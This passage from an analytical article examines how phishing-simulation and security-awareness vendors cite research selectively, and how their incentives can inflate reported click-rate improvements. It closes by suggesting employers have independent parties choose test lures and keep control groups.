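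Vendors can also be selective with research. Adaptive Security quotes Grant Ho, who led the San Diego trial, on how little annual training achieves, then recommends simulations, though the lessons after simulated phishing also did little in that trial. Adaptive also cites ETH Zurich research showing that embedded training can make employees overconfident. It uses this finding to argue against awareness videos, although the finding is evidence against the embedded training that Hoxhunt, Keepnet and Doppel sell.

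Some vendors' claims contradict each other. Keepnet writes that AI tools can "flawlessly mimic" voices and faces, yet promises to teach employees to spot unnatural speech and video glitches. More sensibly, it counts employees as passing if they check the request and report it, whether or not they recognised the fake.

A high failure rate in the first exercise helps a vendor make the sale, and a lower one a year later helps it renew the contract. The vendor usually supplies the lures for both exercises and at least some of the software that counts the failures. Click rates can fall without anyone learning, so results can improve artificially even if the vendor is honest. Doppel says it makes each round harder, which at least works against this, but it gives no figures to support its claim that detection rates then climb.

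Hoxhunt reports that one customer, the engineering consultancy Ramboll, completed more than 100,000 simulations across 17,000 employees, or about six each. Adaptive Security warns that training completion figures measure activity rather than readiness, and the same is true of simulation counts.

Commercial interest doesn't make a finding false. KnowBe4, for example, supported the study by Yin and colleagues, which counted against the industry's usual product. Vendors also have reasons to avoid scandal, and Adaptive Security warns that a simulation that damages trust does more harm than the risk it was meant to reduce. An employer can improve the vendor's incentives by having someone else choose the test lures and by leaving a random group of staff out of the programme until the contract comes up for renewal.
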